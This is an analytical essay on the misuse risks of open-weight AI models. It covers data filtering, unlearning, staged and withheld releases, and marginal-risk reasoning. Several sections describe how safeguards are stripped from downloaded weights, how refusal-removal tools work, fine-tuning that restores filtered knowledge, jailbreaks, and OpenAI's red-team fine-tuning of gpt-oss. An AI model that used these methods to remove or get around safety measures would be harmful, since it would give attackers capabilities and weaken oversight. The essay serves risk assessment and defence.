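Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off its classifiers and cheaply train away its refusals. But if the model never learned something, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes data, computing power and some skill.

Developers can try to produce a model that lacks dangerous knowledge either by keeping dangerous material out of the training data or by training the finished model to unlearn it. So far, the first method has been much harder to undo.

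### Filtering what a model reads

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. They wanted models that knew little about biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

Researchers built a filter for training data by first having a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% contained too few of them to raise concern and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and removed those too closely related to the subject. Because most documents never reached the classifier, it used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

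The researchers tried two levels of strictness. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword search caught, about 8% of the main training data. The weak filter was the same except in the last stage of pretraining, when developers use more specialised text. In that stage, the keyword search caught 9.4% of documents, but the weak filter removed only 5%, because the classifier labelled nearly half of the caught documents harmless. Much of that harmless text is presumably ordinary biology.

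Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but showed no loss of performance elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods after pretraining.

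These models were small, and even the unfiltered one knew little. When the researchers stopped training it, it scored about 50% on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. The result shows that a filter can keep a weak model from learning some facts, but not that it can make a leading model useless to a weapons builder.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An attacker who has the right scientific papers can paste them into the conversation. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for, since an expert can often find the missing documents.

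### Where filtering falls short

Filtering training data doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective in a 2025 test on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. It is hard to know why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do so. Other results suggest that filters work better when they cover a whole field of science rather than a niche topic. A model trained on the rest of microbiology may be able to infer much of a narrow subject that was filtered out.

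Filtering training data may work better as models grow, though the available evidence comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. Larger models learn more from each document, which is a reason to think they might need a stricter filter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect ordinary proteins. On viral proteins, they made only 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement.

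Most of that average loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for influenza's family hardly changed. A developer who reported only the average would mislead readers about which viruses the filter covered.

Cybersecurity is harder to filter out of training data than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. To fix a bug, a programmer has to work out what input triggers it and what the program does next, and an attacker needs to know the same things. A developer could remove every virology paper and still sell a good coding assistant, but removing everything that teaches a model how programs fail would make the assistant bad at coding.

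Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how closely the skill of finding software flaws is linked to the skill of exploiting them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai trained the model to find flaws. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks, also rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, a larger gain than the company had intended.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters from which it had tried to filter out hacking skill while keeping coding skill. It also published a rare comparison of the same model with and without the filtering.

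*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the flawed program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose.

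| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The filtering had a modest effect. It removed 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. Each model had three attempts at each task. If attempts were independent, a fourth would raise the released model's score to about 89%, nearly level with the unfiltered model's. Attempts aren't independent, and the model may never solve some tasks, but an attacker who can run it at home can retry without limit.

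The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot started late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning.

The test also makes it hard to judge how much danger an 81% score indicates. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run code of its choosing when US and UK government testers tried it on ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks were probably easier. Two models that both score near the top of an easy test could still differ widely on harder targets. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives November 4 as the deadline for publishing the weights, which would let outsiders run their own tests.

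Filtering changes the model's capability, so the two versions of K3.1 Pro can't be treated as one model with different safeguards. A classifier on a hosted model leaves the skill available to vetted users, whereas K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking for everyone, including the security teams that Moonshot hopes will use it to check old software. In a safety case, filtering would support the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm, but that argument is hard to make for a model that solves 81% of the hacking tasks.

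Moonshot aims only to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the Indian Express. The company ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but this ranking compares capabilities, not safeguards. The public can use some of those closed models only through classifiers that block most attack work, so a somewhat weaker model without safeguards may be considerably more useful to an ordinary criminal.

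Other developers have taken similar steps. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that the Chinese company Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding malware and collections of working attacks from the training data, and refusal training on cyber requests. It rates the model's ability to carry out attacks on its own as competent but limited. A low score alone can't show whether the filter worked or the model was less capable to begin with, so Moonshot's comparison is valuable.

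### Unlearning and resistance to tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during training, so a developer may discover that it was inadequate only after paying for the whole run. Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects text on the subject to remove and text on the knowledge to keep, then trains the model to do badly on the subject to remove while performing normally on the rest. In one version, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal activations become scrambled whenever it processes text on the forbidden subject.

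Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes last. While training the model, the developer simulates an attack on its weights or internal activations and adjusts the weights until the attack stops working. The developer hopes the model will also resist attacks that weren't simulated.

So far, these methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. As with refusal training, so few examples can only restore knowledge that the model still had. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred training steps. They left one well-known method out of their comparison, partly because in earlier tests it had damaged the model's general abilities and still resisted fine-tuning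 poorly.

Unlearning may still be useful alongside filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering alone couldn't prevent a model from using dangerous documents that someone supplied, but adding circuit breaking made this harder. However, an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents got past every combination they tested.

A newer technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then yields two models. The developer could publish the version without the dangerous knowledge and host the full version for vetted researchers, who would lose no capabilities.

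| Protection | State of the knowledge | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier | Intact | Switching it off |
| Refusal training | Intact | A few dozen examples |
| Unlearning | Mostly hidden | Fewer than 100 examples |
| Filtering from the start | Largely absent | Up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, in a small model |

### Making removal expensive

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning as hard as possible. Whether a protection succeeds depends on who the attackers are and what resources and alternatives they have.

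Even the best result is cheap to reverse if only computing costs are counted. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. In their own largest protein model, restoring the lost performance took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, or about $80. The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can spend up to $30,000, which is more than 300 times the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*.

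The cost of restoring filtered knowledge grows with the size of the model. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, about six times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance* have in total. If it needed the same amount of text as those models, restoring the knowledge might cost around $300. The cost could be much higher, because the larger protein models also needed more text to recover and a model the size of GLM-5.3 doesn't fit on one chip. But an attacker with $30,000 could afford up to a hundred times that estimate.

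Data and skill may be bigger obstacles than money. The $100 estimate is for an attacker who already has a suitable collection of text. A novice would have to know which papers matter, gather hundreds of millions of tokens from them and run the training correctly. Someone who could do all that for virology would probably need less help from the model. The material is easier to find in cybersecurity, since researchers publish detailed accounts of software flaws and how to exploit them.

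Even perfect filtering of training data only leaves a model with no knowledge of the subject. An attacker can still teach it that subject at the usual cost, which falls as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Only tamper-resistant training could in principle raise that cost, by making a model harder to teach than one that never learned the subject, and no method has yet done this reliably.

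Once one person restores the missing knowledge, they can post the altered weights for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. A developer should therefore estimate how hard it would be for the most capable person willing to share the result to restore the knowledge, rather than for the typical attacker.

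A useful claim that a protection works would state the budget, the time allowed and the result. For example, a developer might report that a skilled team with $30,000, a month and no data except what it collected itself recovered less than half of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. Outsiders could check such a claim and repeat the test as prices fell. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so it would need to leave a wide safety margin at release.

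### Releasing the weights in stages

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Before publishing them, it can watch how people use the model, let outsiders test it and change its plans. Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. In Z.ai's tests, the model had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known software flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

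The main benefit of such a delay is a head start for defenders, because attackers can't use the model to find flaws that were repaired before the weights were released. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity and some in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. It has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

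Two weeks is short for this purpose because maintainers have to write each repair before users can install it. The hospital in the earlier example, which takes 90 days to install repairs, would still be exposed for more than two months after the release.

A hosted stage is less useful for discovering misuse. Z.ai could monitor GLM-5.3 during the two weeks of hosting, but an attacker who knew the weights were coming had reason to wait and then use the model unobserved. Stronger refusals wouldn't help for long either. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

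The delay does give the developer a last chance to cancel, but this only matters if the developer has decided in advance which findings would stop the release and is willing to disappoint customers who expect the weights on a certain date. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in August as planned. In contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic keep their vetting requirements in place for as long as they offer their most capable cyber models.

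### Withholding the weights

According to Ding and Anderson, Alibaba launched the latest flagship in its Qwen series in November 2026 without publishing the weights, although Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight model families in the world. People can use the new model only as a hosted service, so how much this lowers the risk depends on Alibaba's other safeguards.

Withholding the weights is the only one of these measures that a developer can reverse completely. Alibaba can publish its weights next year if later tests are reassuring, but Z.ai can't take back GLM-5.3. This is a good reason to wait when the evidence is unclear. Withholding disadvantages businesses that need to run a model on their own machines or adapt it to their work, and researchers who study models by examining their weights. Both these users and attackers still have the older Qwen models.

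Safety may not have been Alibaba's only motive. A developer earns money from every request to a model it hosts, but competitors can offer its downloadable models without paying it. In October, the Chinese government had also proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering software flaws. Under the proposal, large language models that officials consider "world-leading" could also face limits on use abroad. The proposal was still a draft, but a company that had already published its weights would have been unable to make the copies in circulation comply.

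## Whether open-weight release makes risk equal to capability

Publishing a model's weights removes many of the measures that let two deployments of the same model carry different risks. It may seem to follow that, for an open-weight model, a capability test is also a risk assessment. The argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch off the safeguards that a provider would run around a hosted one.
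2. They can also remove the model's built-in refusals quickly and cheaply.
3. Attackers therefore get the pre-mitigation model.
4. Nothing then stands between what the model can do and the harm people do with it, so risk follows capability.

Few people dispute that users of an open-weight model can avoid the provider's safeguards. Casper and colleagues call it trivial for users to disable filters released alongside open weights, and a developer can't investigate requests that never reach its servers or ban the users who make them. The claims about refusals and about risk are more open to question.

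### Removing refusals from downloaded weights

AISI found that a few dozen training examples could undo a model's refusals, but an attacker would still need to know how to train a model. Free software can now remove refusals automatically. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes a test in which the Financial Times used one such tool to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. The tool's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models.

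Many attackers won't need the tool, because other people have already used it and posted the modified models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from spring 2026, reports over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers used one popular technique to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July with any of several labels for missing safeguards. The two counts use different labels, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth.

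Neither count shows how many people use the models or what they use them for. Weidmann reports 13 million downloads of models made with his tool, but one person can download many models. Some uses are legitimate, such as helping police simulate terrorist attacks.

The Financial Times showed that the altered Llama would answer, but didn't measure whether its answers were as good as the original model could have given. Careless alteration can damage a model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI provide better evidence in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss until it refused almost none of their unsafe requests. With only mild adjustments to the training, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as the hard science questions of GPQA. They had OpenAI's own training systems, so a cruder method might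 do more damage. Still, a skilled attacker can probably recover nearly all the capability the model had before safeguards were added, and everyone else can get it once a skilled person shares the altered model.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

Attackers are already using open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. According to Help Net Security's account of the attacks, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), a group that CrowdStrike links to China began using an AI attack framework called ARTEX on October 17. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them.

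The case is weak evidence that removing refusals made the attacks possible. Neither account mentions the group downloading or altering DeepSeek's weights, and DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service. The group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the framework's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

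The attackers may have had few refusals to remove. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is relatively powerful and has very weak cyber safeguards.

### One-off and recurring costs

How well refusals protect against misuse after release depends on whether attackers can remove them with a single effort or must keep spending effort to get around them. In the earlier worked example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and the assistant without safeguards adds 0.78 successful attacks a year. Safeguards that double the time each request takes cut this increase to 0.35.

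Suppose instead that the attackers download the model and each spend $c$ days removing its refusals. After that, they progress as fast as anyone with the bare model, so for an attempt that lasts longer than $c$,

$$p_{\text{open}}(t) = p_{\text{pre}}(t - c)$$

| Attackers give up after | Success with bare model | Safeguards double the time per request | Removal takes 20 days, once | Removal takes an hour, once |
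|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.33% |
| 90 days | 1% | 0.5% | 0.78% | 1% |
| 180 days | 2% | 1% | 1.78% | 2% |
| **Uplift (attacks per year)** | **0.78** | **0.35** | **0.56** | **0.78** |

The one-off 20-day delay is the bigger obstacle for attackers who give up after 30 days, because it uses up two-thirds of their time. But attackers who last 180 days lose only a ninth of theirs, and they account for more than half of the remaining expected successes. A one-off delay would have to last about 50 days to protect as well as the doubling. If the chance of success rose with the square of the time spent, the gap would be wider, with the doubling removing 83% of the uplift and the 20-day delay only 32%.

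Most attackers would also need far less than twenty days to remove the safeguards. If they worked as fast as the Financial Times did in its test, or downloaded a copy from Hugging Face with the safeguards already removed, the time spent on removal would have no visible effect on the uplift.

An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak for a hosted model can also reuse it without further work, but only until the provider patches it. Suppose attackers need 20 days to find a jailbreak, can use it for 20 days before a patch arrives, and must then spend another 20 days finding the next. Repeating the search after every patch would cut the uplift to 0.28, half of what would remain if they had to search only once. Nobody can patch the copy on an attacker's own computer, so an attacker who has removed its refusals never has to remove them again.

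### What still separates capability from risk

Even when attackers have the pre-mitigation model, its capability is only one input to the uplift model. Capability mainly affects $p_{\text{pre}}$, the chance that an attempt of a given length succeeds, which also depends on the attacker's skill and materials and on the target's defences. The number of attempts ($a$), the damage from each success ($D$) and attackers' persistence ($f_T$) are separate inputs. Publishing the weights removes the delay that safeguards cause, but risk still depends on these other factors.

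Computing costs can limit the risk from an open-weight model. In August 2026, researchers told NDTV that they had yet to record an incident involving Kimi K3, which is more powerful than DeepSeek's models, and that they believed hackers found it too expensive to run. If they are right, attackers were doing more damage with DeepSeek's less capable models, the opposite of what we would expect if open-weight release made risk equal to capability.

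Running a model costs money with every request, unlike removing its refusals. In one of the intrusions that CrowdStrike studied, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. This would cost $700 at an illustrative price of 50 cents per million tokens, and $7,000 with a model ten times as expensive. If half the attackers in the worked example could not afford a model, its uplift would fall from 0.78 to 0.39, almost as low as with safeguards that double the time per request.

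Developers can't count on this barrier lasting. Gomes cites an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

The same campaign also depended on what the attackers contributed and how careful their victims had been. A human operator stepped in whenever the agents reached a decision point. To attack a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 export of its mail server's directory. According to Help Net Security, the export contained authentication keys that the victim had probably not replaced since. A novice with the same model wouldn't have had the keys, and they wouldn't have worked if the victim had replaced them. For biological attacks, laboratory skill and materials also remain barriers.

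Release can increase the number of attempts at misuse, however. Some people may hold back from misusing a hosted model because the provider could close their account or report them to the police, a risk they don't face with a private copy. WXXI News reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bombing. If the claim is true and the model ran on the person's own computer, no provider could have noticed.

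Capability comes closest to determining risk when the model's output is itself the harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An offender doesn't need a laboratory or have to get past a security team, so once the model's safeguards are gone, little besides the fear of prosecution prevents the harm.

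### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals restores access to abilities it already had, but further training can also teach it new skills. An open-weight model's harmful capability may therefore rise above the level its developer measured at release.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how capable an attacker could make the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The researchers took the larger of the two gpt-oss models, removed its refusals, and used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make one version as good as possible at biology and another as good as possible at hacking.

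They compared the results mainly with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent the most an attacker could get from it by jailbreaking.

The biology version learned to search the web and trained on specialised questions, including some about mistakes that the researchers had deliberately planted in laboratory protocols. They then gave it four tests:

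| Test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished protocols | Worse |

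On the Gryphon test, the public version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline. A developer that tested only the public version would have missed this capability. But the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran four further tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

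Training gpt-oss for cyberattacks achieved much less. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals made no difference because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

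Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a copy of software for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would probably attract attention. The same capability would therefore pose different risks in the two settings, even with every safeguard removed.

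OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach "High" in either field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study is a much better guide to the risk of release than a count of refusals, but how reassuring it is depends heavily on the comparison with o3. OpenAI, which wanted to release gpt-oss, had itself judged o3 to be below the threshold. By then o3 had matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, so a model of similar ability wasn't obviously harmless. The study also compared only the models' capabilities, although the public could use o3 only with safeguards.

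The true ceiling may also be higher than Wallace and colleagues found. They acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their supporting software was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, which suggests that specialised training added relatively little. But further training can add much more. Moonshot's more than doubled Kimi K3's score on the company's hacking test, even after the company had removed security material. Few attackers could match Moonshot's resources, though a government might.

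### Replies from defenders of open weights

Defenders of open release point out that hosted models aren't secure either. Gomes argues that restricting downloads doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because customers can also undo a model's refusals through a hosted fine-tuning service. Hackers also use hosted models. Researchers told NDTV that a company used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and that a group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

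Attackers might also steal a hosted model's weights. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that theft could give attackers the most capable models without any of the precautions that developers take before an open release. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

These are good reasons not to treat a hosted model as safe, but occasional failure is much less harmful than permanent failure. Suppose a hosted model's safeguards double attackers' time for 11 months of the year and fail completely for one. The average uplift over the year is about 0.38, roughly half the 0.78 from an unprotected download. The estimate is crude, since attackers could save answers during the month without safeguards, but the two uplifts would be equal only if the safeguards failed all year.

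Another reply is that many people don't run open models themselves. The largest ones need expensive computers, so users often pay a hosting company to run them. That company can screen requests and ban accounts, just as the original developer could. Gomes expects that affordable, monitored cloud services would keep more activity where someone can audit it, but he gives no figure for how much use goes through such services now.

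This helps most with people who never look for an alternative. A determined attacker can choose the most permissive host, and some hosts advertise that they have no safeguards. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to altered versions of GLM-5.3 and other open-weight models. The company offers customers an optional moderation layer but hasn't introduced robust identity checks. Its co-founder says the service lets defenders reproduce attackers' behaviour and "move as fast as possible".

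Sites that distribute weights can also take altered models down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual users, although anyone who already has a copy can post it elsewhere. Hugging Face has removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that many altered models remained.

The strongest argument for open release is that it helps defenders and researchers. Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model when hosted ones refused to analyse an attack. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Hospitals and other organisations with confidential data can also run an open model without sending records to another company, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt one to their needs. Weidmann also told NPR that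 if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent.

Some of these benefits reduce risk. If researchers use an open model to find and repair software flaws, an attacker's chance of success falls. Other benefits, such as privacy or better support for a neglected language, may justify accepting some risk but don't make an attack less likely. Openness can also weaken safeguards on other models. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

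None of these replies gives a developer a way to correct a mistake. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a hosting company stops filtering, or someone discovers a better way to train a model for attacks, the weights will still be available. A developer that releases a model therefore relies on a forecast of what people will be able to do with it over the following years, as computing gets cheaper and supporting software improves. Defences may improve too, but the developer can't withdraw the model if they don't.

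Open weights can't be recalled once released, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence than for a hosted launch, but not to withhold every model. If a model is too weak to help an attacker even after extensive further training, being able to recall it matters little. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, widening access as developers provide credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They also warn against treating the lack of a catastrophe to date as evidence of safety.

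### The most accurate form of the claim

Releasing a model's weights makes its risk approximately equal to that of the model before safeguards were added, including any improvements attackers can afford to make. That risk still depends on who the attackers are, what else they need and how well their targets defend themselves. If two open-weight models cost the same to run and become available to the same attackers at the same time, the more capable one will usually be more dangerous. That no longer follows if attackers can't afford to run the stronger model, or if the harm from one model also requires a laboratory while the harm from the other requires only a computer.

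Open-weight release changes what a developer has to show beforehand. The developer of a hosted model can argue that attackers will give up before they get past the safeguards. If someone can remove a downloadable model's refusals in an hour, its developer must instead show that the model can't give attackers enough help to cause unacceptable harm, even after further training, or that attackers' other difficulties and society's defences will keep the harm acceptably low. The developer has little control over those difficulties and defences, and they may change after release.

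## How unprotected alternatives limit what safeguards achieve

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. An attacker refused by a hosted model can turn to the best unprotected one, so the safeguards deny the attacker only the capability that the hosted model has beyond the unprotected one. The operator of the covert biology platform made this kind of switch after Anthropic's bans.

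In the worked example of 100 attackers a year, a strong hosted model without safeguards raises the chance of success at 180 days from 0.2% to 2%. Suppose attackers can also use a weaker open-weight model that raises the chance to 1.2% once someone has removed its refusals, and that each uses whichever model gives the better chance.

| Models available to attackers | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|
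| None | 0.087 |
| Strong hosted model, with safeguards that double the time per request | 0.433 |
| Weaker open-weight model | 0.52 |
| Both of these | 0.52 |
| Strong hosted model without safeguards | 0.867 |

In this example, perfect safeguards on the hosted model would prevent 0.78 attacks a year if attackers had no alternative, but only 0.35 with the open-weight model available. Safeguards that just double the time requests take also prevent 0.35, because they already make the hosted model less useful to attackers than the open-weight one. Attackers switch once requests take more than about 1.7 times as long, and strengthening the safeguards beyond that point inconveniences legitimate users without preventing more attacks.

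Real attackers don't always switch to unprotected models. Many of those in Anthropic's threat report kept using Claude although open-weight models were available, perhaps because Claude was better or more convenient. If half the attackers in the example gave up on AI when the hosted model refused them, perfect safeguards would prevent 0.56 attacks a year.

Attackers may combine unprotected models, which can make the alternative to a safeguarded model stronger than any single one of them. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports one practitioner's small test of open-weight models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than GLM-5.1 but approached the problems differently, so the two together could do more than either alone.

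### Marginal risk and its baseline

A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for assessing it. An assessor first identifies a threat and works out what risk and defences would exist without open models. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons insufficient to establish the marginal risk.

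How much risk a release adds depends on the baseline. In the example, publishing the strong model's weights adds 0.78 attacks a year compared with a world without AI, but 0.35 compared with a world that already has the weaker open-weight model. Publishing them would add no attacks if a rival had already published an equally strong model.

GLM-5.3 shows how much it can matter which alternatives people are able to use. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the model built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. GLM-5.3 added almost nothing compared with Mythos Preview, but only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, so it wasn't an alternative for most criminals. They could use Kimi K3, which had built no complete attack in 41 attempts when government testers tested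 it a month before GLM-5.3's release. Different teams ran these tests, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it is large enough to support Fasano and colleagues' view that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

The most informative baseline for assessing misuse is what the relevant attackers can already use without safeguards. Comparing a model with a restricted one instead shows who is ahead in capability.

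### The Fable 5 bypass as a test

After the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic made a marginal risk argument by pointing out that less capable models could produce the same results. It tested eight models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, which could both find the flaws and write the attack demonstration.

Kimi K2.7 matters most because an attacker could have run it on a private computer and got the same results without bypassing anything. The other seven models are hosted, so their providers can block requests and ban users, and an attacker might have trouble using them too. On this evidence, the bypass added very little risk.

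However, the comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, and Anthropic had an interest in the answer. It doesn't show how often each model succeeds or how much guidance it needs. A model may easily find a flaw when someone points it at the right piece of code, but miss it when searching a whole program.

The same reasoning suggests that some safeguards should loosen over time. Anthropic already considers it low-risk to find flaws that other available models can find. As open-weight models improve, more of what Anthropic's classifiers block will fall into this category, and blocking it will hinder defenders more than attackers.

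### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that total risk can keep rising even if each release adds little. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds fewer than 0.1 attacks a year to the risk from models already available. Ten developers publish models in turn, each adding 0.09. Every release passes, but the expected number of attacks rises from 0.087 a year to 0.987, more than eleven times as many.

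Developers can also raise the baseline for one another. Moonshot, for example, compares its open-weight releases with closed models that have been public for at least three months, so each more capable closed model allows a more capable open-weight release a few months later.

One solution is for the regulator to measure every release against a fixed baseline, a world without AI. The second release would then fail, because the first two together add 0.18. Another is to set an absolute limit on the total. With a limit of 0.5 attacks a year, the fifth release would fail.

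Once nine models are available, withholding the tenth prevents only 0.09 attacks a year, however high the total has become. Using a fixed baseline would hold the tenth developer responsible for risk it can't remove. Marginal risk is therefore the right measure of what one developer's decision changes, provided the comparison uses models already released rather than ones that rivals might release soon. A government that can set rules for all ten developers, or pay for better defences, should look at total risk.

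### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones in hacking. The institute matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each to the older closed model that performed most similarly, then counted the months between their releases.

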